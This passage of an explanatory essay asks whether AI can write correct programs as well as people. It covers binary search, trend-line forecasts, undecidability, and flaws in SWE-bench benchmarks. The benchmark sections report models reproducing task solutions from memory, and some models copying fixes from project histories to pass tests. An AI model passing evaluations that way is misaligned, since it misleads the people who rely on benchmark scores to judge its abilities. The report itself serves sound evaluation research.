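# Can software match human programmers at writing correct programs, and can trend lines tell us?

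## What counts as a correct program, and the argument from trend lines

A computer program is a set of exact instructions for a machine, and until recently people wrote nearly all programs themselves. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, can now write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Can software come to write correct programs as well as people do, and can anyone predict when? Researchers have measured the abilities of AI systems for years, and the measurements rise steeply. Some forecasters extend the curve to predict when software will match human programmers. Other people think such a curve cannot support that forecast.

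The disagreement is partly about what the words mean. In computer science, "correct" has an exact meaning that is stricter than most people expect, and "as well as people do" can mean half a dozen different things. A program of fewer than twenty lines can illustrate both problems.

### Binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by first looking up the middle entry. If that entry is too small, the value can only be in the upper half, and if it is too large, only in the lower half. The program discards the other half and repeats the process on what is left. Searching a list of a billion entries this way takes about thirty steps, compared with up to a billion for a search that starts at the beginning.

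A specification is a statement of what a program must do for every allowed input. Here the allowed inputs are all pairs of a sorted list and a value. The program must return a position where the value appears, or zero if the value is not in the list, which is roughly how the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer states it in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*. A program is correct if it meets its specification on every allowed input, including those nobody has tried. Unsorted lists are not allowed inputs, so a program that fails on them can still be correct.

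The usual way to check a program is to test it, which here means running it on one list and one value and comparing the result with the expected one. A test suite is a set of such inputs with their expected results. One failed test proves a program incorrect, and Meyer finds such tests for several plausible versions of binary search, using lists of one or two entries. One version runs forever on the list [0, 0] when the value is 1. Another misses the only entry of a one-entry list. A later one tries to read past the end of the list, and the next reports the value at position 3 of a list with two entries.

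A right result proves very little about whether a program is correct. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years.

The alternative is an argument that covers all inputs at once. For a loop (a section of code that the machine repeats), the argument works like mathematical induction. The programmer picks a statement, called the loop invariant, and shows that it is true before the first repetition and that each repetition keeps it true. For binary search, the invariant is roughly that every entry below the remaining stretch of the list is smaller than the value being sought, and every entry above it is larger. If that stretch shrinks to nothing,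 the value is not in the list. The programmer also shows that the stretch gets shorter with each repetition, so the loop must end.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, using a proof that a machine checks. Meyer invites his readers to verify binary search with AutoProof, a tool from ETH Zurich that works on the program's text and runs no tests. The developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, say verification is attractive because it covers all possible cases, while tests cover only the cases they reach.

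So far this looks like a simple ranking, with proof above testing. What happened to binary search complicates it. Jon Bentley, a computer scientist, used the method in his column *Programming Pearls* in 1983 as an example of how to write a correct program, and he supplied a proof. Joshua Bloch later wrote the version in Java's standard library, the code that comes with the Java language. Both men computed the middle position in the obvious way:

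`mid = (low + high) / 2`

An ordinary integer in Java has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the search has narrowed to positions between low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000. Both numbers fit, but their sum, 3,500,000,000, does not, so it wraps around to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, when the middle position should have been 1,750,000,000. There is no entry at a negative position, so a Java program stops with an error, and a program in C may do anything.

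OpenJDK's *JDK 5045582* (2004), an entry in the Java developers' bug list, reports a failed search for the last value in a list of 1.1 billion entries. The first five steps work correctly, but at the sixth, low and high add up to 2,165,624,999, and the program looks for an entry at position −1,064,671,149. Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006) brought the error to a wide audience. It had been in his own Java code for about nine years and in Bentley's published program for about two decades.

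The error survived Bentley's proof because he reasoned about whole numbers in the mathematician's sense, which have no largest member. For those numbers his argument holds, but a proof is only as good as the specification and the description of the machine that go into it. Meyer points out that Bentley, in his 1983 column, called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and listed word overflow, which is this very error, among the things left to prove. Testing missed the error because it appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. Even after the bug was found, Martin Buchholz noted in *Big.java*, the test file for it, that a proper test needs too much memory, and suggested 25 gigabytes for anyone with a big enough machine.

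Computing `low + (high - low) / 2` fixes the error, because it gives the same midpoint without forming the large sum. Bloch also offered a different fix for C and C++, but that was wrong too. He corrected it in 2008, after an engineer at Nokia noticed that the C standard did not guarantee its result.

### What it would mean to match human programmers

Bentley and Bloch were expert programmers working on a small, famous problem, yet by the strict definition both published an incorrect program. Writing correct programs and matching human programmers are therefore separate targets. Software could match people and still write incorrect programs as often as they do. It could also write perfect small functions and be of little use for the rest of a programmer's job.

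Whether software can match human programmers depends on which programmers are the standard. The best professionals are far more skilled than the median one, but even they make mistakes. Donald Knuth, whom Meyer quotes, wrote that many good programmers got binary search wrong the first few times.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. A system that solves a given problem with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, of producing at least one right answer in ten attempts. Whether this should count as a 97% success rate depends on whether anyone can identify the right answer among the ten. If the task is verifiable, meaning that its result can be checked quickly and automatically, a computer can do this, and the additional attempts require almost no extra human effort. Otherwise, someone has to read the ten programs to find a correct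 one.

The comparison should account for review for the same reason. Professional programmers rarely release a first draft; colleagues read it, a test suite runs, and the author fixes the problems that turn up. Checking only one side's work favours that side, as when such a team is compared with an AI system's unreviewed output, or an AI system with a checker is compared with a lone programmer in an exam. Including cost can also reverse a result, particularly if it covers the hours of the person who wrote the specification and reviewed the answer.

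Correctness is also harder to achieve in larger programs. Dijkstra observed that if each component of a program is right with probability *p*, a program of *N* components is right with probability of roughly *p*^*N*. With *p* = 0.999, a program of 1,000 components has about a 37% chance of containing no error, and one of 10,000 components has less than one chance in 20,000. The formula is crude, since it treats errors as independent and all parts as equally hard, but it explains why success on small functions is weak evidence of success on large systems. Large systems also stay in use for years. Their users ask for changes, the specification is revised, and whoever makes the next change has to understand the existing code.

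Some forecasters set the bar at an "automated coder", an AI system that could do all the programming work of a leading AI company's engineers, though their exact definitions vary. This is a much higher bar than beating the median programmer once on a short problem with a clear specification.

### Trend lines

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A trend line is a curve fitted to past measurements and extended to predict later ones. In AI the curve is most often an exponential, which multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If its doubling time is *d*, a score of *y* today becomes *y* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after a time *t*.

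Exponentials are awkward to draw on ordinary graph paper because the last few points dwarf the others. A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as high as the step from 50 to 100. An exponential is a straight line on such an axis, which makes it easy to extend with a ruler.

The main alternative to an exponential is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with a sigmoid that starts at the same value and grows almost as fast at first, but has a ceiling of 100. The sigmoid's formula is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−*t*)), with *t* in years. The numbers are invented for illustration. "Height" is the position on a logarithmic axis, measured in doublings above the starting value.

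| Year | Exponential | Height | Sigmoid | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 39.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 72.1 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 91.2 | 6.5 |

In year 4 the two curves differ by about 13%. Someone whose measurements stop there and are uncertain by 20% cannot tell which curve the data follow. By year 10 the predictions differ by a factor of eleven.

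Exponential growth also makes a forecast less sensitive to errors in estimating the human level. Suppose a forecaster puts that level at 1,000 times today's score, and the score doubles every six months. Software would then reach it after ten doublings, or five years. If the human level is really 10,000 times today's score, software reaches it only 20 months later. An error in the doubling time changes the date more. If each doubling takes nine months instead of six, the original five years become seven and a half.

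### The argument in four premises

The argument from trend lines, as applied to programming, runs as follows.

1. A score of AI systems' ability has risen regularly for years.
2. The score measures the skill in question.
3. The regularity will last.
4. The line therefore reaches the human level, and parity comes, at about a given date.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this kind of forecast for AI capability in general. It places AI models on a single scale, on which the best ones had improved by 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units and bring the best score to about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper converts that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks. A time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The researchers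 call their extrapolation naive and warn that it ignores whatever drives the trend.

A trend-line forecast is worth taking seriously for three reasons. First, the usual alternative is intuition, which has a known bias. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people tend to expect change in a straight line and so underrate anything that doubles. Second, separate trends can be checked against each other. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a forecaster has grounds for more confidence if computing power, benchmark scores and the length of feasible tasks all point the same way. Third, a forecaster can notice that earlier predictions of a trend's end were wrong without knowing why the trend holds.

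Doubters object to each premise. They say the rise may look regular only because of the scale, starting year and systems chosen for the plot.

Their objection to the score itself follows from the binary search example. If a benchmark marks programs by running tests, a high score means that the programs passed those tests, as Bentley's program did. The tasks may also be shorter and better specified than a programmer's real work. Even *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, which extends an exponential trend to 2030, leaves open whether it applies to real-world tasks.

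People argue most about the premise that the regularity will last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concedes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) interprets METR's measurements as a sigmoid that will level off soon unless another large advance arrives. Doubters also cite supersonic passenger travel, which forecasters once expected to become routine. But even if progress follows a sigmoid, the argument still works if the ceiling is above the human level. If human level in the table above is a score of 50, the exponential reaches it after 5.6 years and the sigmoid after 6.6. If human level is 200, the sigmoid never reaches it. The early part of the curve contains almost no information about whether the ceiling is above or below the human level.

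The last step needs a definite human level on the scale, and that level depends on which meaning of "match" is used. A system with a 17-week time horizon at 50% success fails half of its 17-week tasks. An employer who needs 99 successes in 100 needs a different trend line, which reaches that task length at a later date. The date is also imprecise, because the 95% interval around those 17 weeks runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, or about three and a half doublings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a doubling time of roughly five months, so the interval spans about a year and a half.

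## What theory says about machines writing correct programs

If AI progress levels off below the human level, the forecast fails however regular the trend has been. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do certain tasks, one of which sounds a lot like checking other programs for errors. Such a mathematical limit would keep machines below the human level only if it did not also apply to people.

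### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Many cases are easy, but no single procedure gets all of them right. Alan Turing usually gets the credit for this result, from a paper he finished in 1936, and Christopher Strachey later gave a very short proof. Suppose someone has written a procedure, `halts`, that accepts any program, always finishes, and always gives the right answer. Anyone can then write this program:

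```
def g():
    if halts(g):
        loop_forever()
```

`g` loops forever if `halts(g)` returns true and stops if it returns false. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. Patching it to handle `g` doesn't help, because the same trick works on the patched version.

Real computers have finite memory, so a program running on one must eventually either stop or return the machine to an earlier state. In principle, one could find out whether the program stops by running it until one of these happens. But a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so this could take too long to be practical.

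In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide such a property correctly for all programs. Meeting a given specification is normally a property of this kind.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program meets the specification "return the square of the input". To find out whether program *a* halts on input *i*, we could write a program *t* that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. If *a* halts on *i*, *t* is a correct squaring program. Otherwise, *t* never returns anything. The checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem.

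### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about a single procedure that takes every program and always stops with a correct yes or no. Relaxing any part of that removes the obstacle. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) starts from a procedure that may also answer "unknown". That version is trivial to solve by answering "unknown" every time, so the practical work is making that answer rare. The paper describes a method that builds the argument for termination in pieces and can scale to large programs, which the older method never did. Tools have since proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

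Another way to relax the requirement is to accept only programs that come with a proof of correctness. This matters most for a machine that writes code, because it can stick to programs that are easy to prove correct. A programmer who needs a squaring function, for example, writes `return n * n` and has no reason to consider *t*. Rice's theorem is therefore much less of a problem for whoever writes the program than for a checker that must rule on every program it is given.

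Program writers do face some limits. Consider a specification of a kind that customers rarely ask for: "print 1 if program *a* halts on input *i*, and 0 if it does not". For any particular *a* and *i*, one of two one-line programs is correct, but no procedure can pick the right one every time, because it would then solve the halting problem.

People have shown no sign that they can always spot an endless loop either. A dozen lines of code can search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding it. The program halts only if such a number exists, which is the question Christian Goldbach raised in 1742. Someone who could always spot an endless loop could answer it by reading the code, but mathematicians have worked on it for centuries without settling it.

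### The claim that human minds escape

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1959 that human minds are exempt from these limits. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a related argument in a 1989 book, and also hypothesized that quantum mechanics is essential to explaining consciousness.

They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Suppose *F* is a consistent system of axioms and rules that a machine can apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to build a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". Because *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, so *G* is true. Now suppose someone claims that a machine fully models Lucas's mathematical ability, and let *F* be the system that generates everything the machine can prove. Lucas can see that *G* is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the machine is not a complete model of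 his ability.

Most scholars reject this argument. They usually reply that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove this conditional statement too. To assert *G* outright, Lucas would have to know that *F* is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish that for a system complicated enough to match a mathematician.

Human mathematics may not be consistent. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) collects examples of respected mathematicians getting proofs wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Cauchy, Lamé and Kummer each believed they had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Gödel's theorem does not apply to a reasoner that sometimes asserts falsehoods, whether it is a person or a machine.

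The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a neater reply, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that his mind is inferior to theirs.

Lucas and Penrose's argument is the only one of these designed to separate people from machines, and I would not rely much on it. Even if it worked, it would have little bearing on programming, because correctness proofs like the one for binary search need only elementary mathematics that proof tools already handle.

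### Finding a proof and checking one

In a formal proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A checker checks the lines in order, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Finding the proof can be far harder. With ten plausible moves at each step, there are 10^50 possible sequences of 50 steps, while confirming the right one takes 50 checks. A machine could in principle try every candidate proof in order of length, and it would eventually find a proof if one exists but would search forever if none does.

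De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would run to about two thousand pages, even taking set theory and elementary analysis for granted. A proof that long is hopeless for a human reader, but it would be a small file for a computer.

Repeated attempts are useful when programs are easy to check. A machine that succeeds in only 1% of independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 500, and the checker rejects the failures without anyone reading them. Tests are less reliable than such a checker because wrong programs can pass them. If 1% of attempts are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass the tests, a program that passes has one chance in three of being correct, and making more attempts does not improve those odds. Real attempts are also not independent, since a machine that misinterprets a problem may fail 500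 times for the same reason.

People can use proof checkers too, so they also benefit when checking a solution is easier than finding one. But a machine can write 500 versions of every function and check each one, which no person will do, so theory, if anything, favours the machine here.

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, argues that today's AI cannot come close to guaranteeing that a realistic system is correct, because it produces only likely answers and, by Dijkstra's formula, small chances of error in each part compound. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to human programmers, whose modules are not certain to be correct either. Proving each module correct would remove most of the compounding, whoever wrote it, but the specifications might still not fit together or might not describe what anyone wanted.

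### Deciding what the program should do

A specification can be wrong in very simple ways. Suppose someone wants a sorting program and specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, which omits the requirement that the output contain the same entries as the input. A machine that makes thousands of attempts may well find this program first, because it is the easiest to prove correct under the specification.

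*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) is the classic account in software engineering of why programming is hard. It divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the nature of software, and accidental ones, which come from the way people currently produce it. Working out a program's interlocking concepts is an essential difficulty, while expressing them in code is mostly an accidental one. High-level languages raised productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental work, such as dealing with the machine's registers and bits. Brooks expected no single development in the following decade to bring even a tenfold improvement.

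If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be 0.9. Meyer puts coding at 10 to 20% of the cost of a professional software project. By that estimate, a tool that made coding free and changed nothing else would raise output per dollar by a factor of 1.25 at most.

Brooks's argument is a good reason not to expect too much from a tool that only writes code, but it does not show that machines cannot do the rest. He thought the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it", and he doubted that the AI of the 1980s would help much with that. But his distinction is between kinds of work, so a machine that also designs the system and questions the client is working on the essential part.

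Brooks wrote that clients do not know what they want and cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. This is a problem for any programmer. He proposed building prototypes and revising the requirements as clients used them. Machines that write code quickly make this easier. Meyer, who is not an enthusiast for such machines, reports that entrepreneurs already get demonstration versions of new products in days, without programmers.

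### Parnas on missile defence

David Parnas described a case in which even prototypes would not help. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the organisation in charge of the project put Parnas on a panel about its computing. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the software.

One of the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) is about automatic programming, in which people write a specification and a computer produces the program. Parnas traced the idea to a paper from the 1940s, in which the "automatic" part was punching the right holes in a paper tape. The phrase later referred to languages such as FORTRAN. He concluded that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

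Parnas also argued that if a specification describes a method for solving the problem, writing it is already programming. If it states only the desired result, he said, the generated program is usually "woefully inefficient", and people make mistakes in writing such specifications too. His point about mistakes still holds, but the one about efficiency is now weaker for ordinary software, since people get usable programs from descriptions that mention no method. The efficiency point may hold up better for the systems that mainly concerned him, which have limited computing power and strict deadlines.

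Parnas's objection to missile defence was more basic. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, using whatever equipment had survived the attack. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the war would be too short for repairs. He argued that without the information to write a trustworthy specification, automatic programming was "no help at all" and a proof of correctness would mean nothing. These problems remain whether a person or a machine writes the program. Parnas said he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and asked whether any human expert could reliably tell the warheads from the decoys.

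Parnas had also worked on a more ordinary project. In 1977 two US Navy research centres asked him to rebuild a real-time Navy program using the best academic methods. They expected this to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. His team showed that complete and precise requirements documents were possible. Making the decisions that went into them was harder, and the team often could not do so before trying the system out.

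### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues attacked formal verification itself. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Proofs about programs are so long and dull, they thought, that nobody will ever do this with them. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification, and predicted that the message "VERIFIED" will never appear for a real program.

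That prediction was wrong. Meyer cites a survey of formally verified systems in industrial use, although he says verification is still rare. The argument from readers is also much weaker when a machine checks the proof, because people then need to trust only the checker and the specification. A critic who had replied in the same journal with a *Letter to the Editor* later complained that the paper had chosen the most naive supporters of verification as its opponents, but admitted there were quite a few of them.

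Some of the paper's other objections are harder to answer. A specification is easy to trust only if someone can read it, and De Millo and colleagues point out that specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems. Payroll for the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. The problem is smaller for a limited property, such as never reading past the end of a list, because it takes one line to state however long the program is. But a payroll program with that property can still calculate pay incorrectly.

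They also note that a proof is useful only if the specification and the program come from independent sources. In practice, programmers revise each in light of the other. I think this objection matters more with AI. If one system misreads a request and writes both the specification and the program, the two will agree and the proof will succeed. The same can happen to a person who writes both. In either case, the remedy is a second author or a careful reader.

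Finally, what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other is also informal and can't be proved correct. Human programmers have to take this step every time they write a program.

### Combining AI with proof tools

Meyer accepts most of this but still wants more verification. He argues that telling an AI system what to build is requirements engineering, one of the hardest parts of the job. Companies can manage with vague requirements because programmers fill the gaps with common sense, but a machine that follows the same requirements literally may produce the wrong thing. He is less concerned about casual software, such as a script for planning a dance club's events, but wants proof that business software and systems whose failure could be catastrophic are correct.

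Meyer's evidence against relying on AI alone includes an experiment in which he and colleagues gave programmers faulty programs to fix with help from a language model. Sometimes the model made a credible but wrong suggestion, and the programmer followed it with more unsuccessful requests, usually giving up after a few steps. Meyer thinks such errors are inherent in systems that compute the most likely answer. That would separate machines from careful human reasoners, but it is a claim about how current systems behave, and no theorem settles it, so it has to be tested by experiment.

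Meyer proposes that AI suggest parts of both the program and its specification, including the loop invariants that many programmers find daunting. A proof tool such as AutoProof or Dafny checks whether the program and specification agree, and people and AI revise whichever is wrong. They work in small steps because in practice nobody gets both right at the first attempt. Meyer concedes that AI can now introduce errors into the specification as well as the program, and that most of the potential is still unrealised.

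Zhou et al. (2025), in *Position*, suggest a system that would translate each proposed specification into ordinary language, explain its effect on the code, and let the user approve it, reject it or ask for changes. Users would not have to read formulas. But the proof is about the formula, so they would also have to trust that the translation is accurate.

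## How AI-written programs fare when judged by tests

Few programs come with a formal specification, let alone a proof, so most evidence about how well AI systems program comes from running their programs on test inputs. Testing takes little effort and works on any program that runs, but, as Dijkstra pointed out, it can reveal bugs without ever proving that none remain. Researchers have spent several years studying how much this matters in practice.

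### From a task to a pass rate

A coding benchmark pairs each task with a test suite that the AI system does not see. The system reads the task and returns a program. A script runs the program on the hidden tests and counts the task as solved only if every test passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

OpenAI's HumanEval is a simple early benchmark. According to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025), it has 164 handwritten tasks, each with the first line of a function, a description in English, a few examples and an average of 7.7 tests. The usual score is pass@*k*, which *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) defines as the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests. Pass@10 is generous because the hidden tests are used to find the good program among the ten.

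With fewer than eight tests per task, wrong programs can easily pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates more test inputs by asking a language model for them and by making small changes to existing ones. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has the same tasks as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests, or roughly 600 per task. Scores fell because the new tests caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the old ones. A reduced version with 47 times fewer tests worked about as well as the full one, so well-chosen inputs matter more than a large number of them.

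### SWE-bench and its repairs

HumanEval's functions are short and stand alone, but professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests this second kind of work. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human programmer has already resolved.

One such issue concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` is meant to find numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder after division. A user reported that it omitted 0 when asked for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Zero is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, which leaves no remainder. An AI system gets the text of this report and the whole library as it stood before the repair, and has to edit the code.

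The human programmer's repair was submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the official version. SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from the project. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others check that the repair doesn't break something else, so they pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The AI system's change must pass all of them.

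Some of these tests, which were not written as exam questions, turned out to be unfair. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the code had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the AI system could not read. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated that only 5 to 10% of those 500 tasks were flawed.

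Scores on the new set rose quickly at first. The best models resolved 40 to 52% of the issues in early 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Progress then slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task involves changing the diagrams drawn by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task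 never mentions, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. In the SymPy task, for instance, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the AI system mentions only the missing zero. Models often fixed that issue but still failed the tests.

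A failed test proves a program incorrect only if the test itself follows from the specification. In these 82 tasks it often did not.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that AI progress in programming was levelling off, because scores have to flatten as they near the maximum, whether or not the models keep improving.

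Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or human solutions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the description and the human repair, down to the line numbers. This is hard to prevent because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

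OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The benchmark has longer tasks, and the best pass rate on the public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To find the broken tasks, OpenAI used an automatic filter that picked out 286 suspicious ones. AI agents (models that can run programs and inspect files) then investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision, which confirmed 200 as broken. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249. An independent commentator who checked the whole set, in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%, depending on how much guessing one thinks a fair task may require.

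### Errors in both directions

Most of these flaws make AI systems look worse than they are, because correct programs fail. OpenAI's second audit also found tests with the opposite flaw, which cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete program passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the public tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. The first audit was unlikely to find many such cases, because it looked only at tasks that a model had trouble solving, and tests that let wrong programs through make a task look easy.

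The 80.3% score appears to include a fair number of undeserved passes. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, as the engineers found, a system that solved every sound task would score 65.9% on those tasks alone. The other 14.4 points must come from broken tasks. Weak tests can account for at most 9.4 of them, so at least 5 points come from tasks with unfair tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. With the agents' lower counts, that minimum is still about 3.6 points. A model might pass such a task by a lucky guess or by following the project's habits, but it might also have memorized the answer or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

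The two kinds of error do not reliably cancel out, so a system that scores 80% could be writing correct programs for 90% of the tasks or for 65% of them. But the rise from 23.3% is too large for these errors to explain easily, since the tasks stayed the same while the models changed.

Scores on newer test-based benchmarks are also nearing the maximum. The developers of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, run their own benchmark for AI agents. Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that each model failed only a handful of times in the August 2026 results. Only a quarter of the failed runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had touched the files that needed the repair.

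### Contests against people

In programming contests, unlike in these benchmarks, human programmers take the same test as AI systems. The problems are also new, so an AI system cannot have memorised the answers.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of university students five hours to solve algorithmic problems. At the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12, which no human team managed. OpenAI said its system had the same time limit and problem files as the students and submitted its programs to an official judge (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest on its ninth submission. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's system could run its own code but had no internet access. A Google system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think,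 solved 10 problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have put it in second place.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, holds a World Tour Finals for 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. In the heuristic division, contestants write programs for an open-ended problem with no correct answer, and the best-performing program wins. In 2025 an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours but lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. In 2026 the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, and OpenAI's system won easily. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho said people would probably need at least a few more days to match its result, though he called this hard to predict.

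The algorithm division is a more direct test of whether software can write correct programs, because each answer is right or wrong. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all of them for 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved the third or the fifth problem. Two hours in, the system had made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems, and it needed about three hours for the first of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). An OpenAI researcher said the underlying model was comparable to GPT-5.6, a commercial product, with a little added software that let it use more computing power. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the scoring rules left little room for favouritism.

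The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI's system did about as well as the median contestant in 2024 and ranked sixth against 330 contestants in 2025. In August 2026, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, says the system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The gold medal threshold was 361.12, and the best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

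Ginsburg's results on the previous year's problems show how much repeated attempts help. Further training on contest problems raised a smaller Nemotron model's score by 161 points, from 130 to 291. Letting the trained model write many different solutions, evaluate them and revise them added another 177 points, bringing its score to 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3.

On these contests, then, software has passed the best human programmers, and by a wide margin at AtCoder. The contests leave out a good deal of a programmer's job, however:

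- The problem statement is a nearly complete specification. Somebody else has already decided what the program should do, which Brooks considered the hard part.
- Programs are short and start from an empty file. Psyho describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as needing a great deal of thought and relatively little code.
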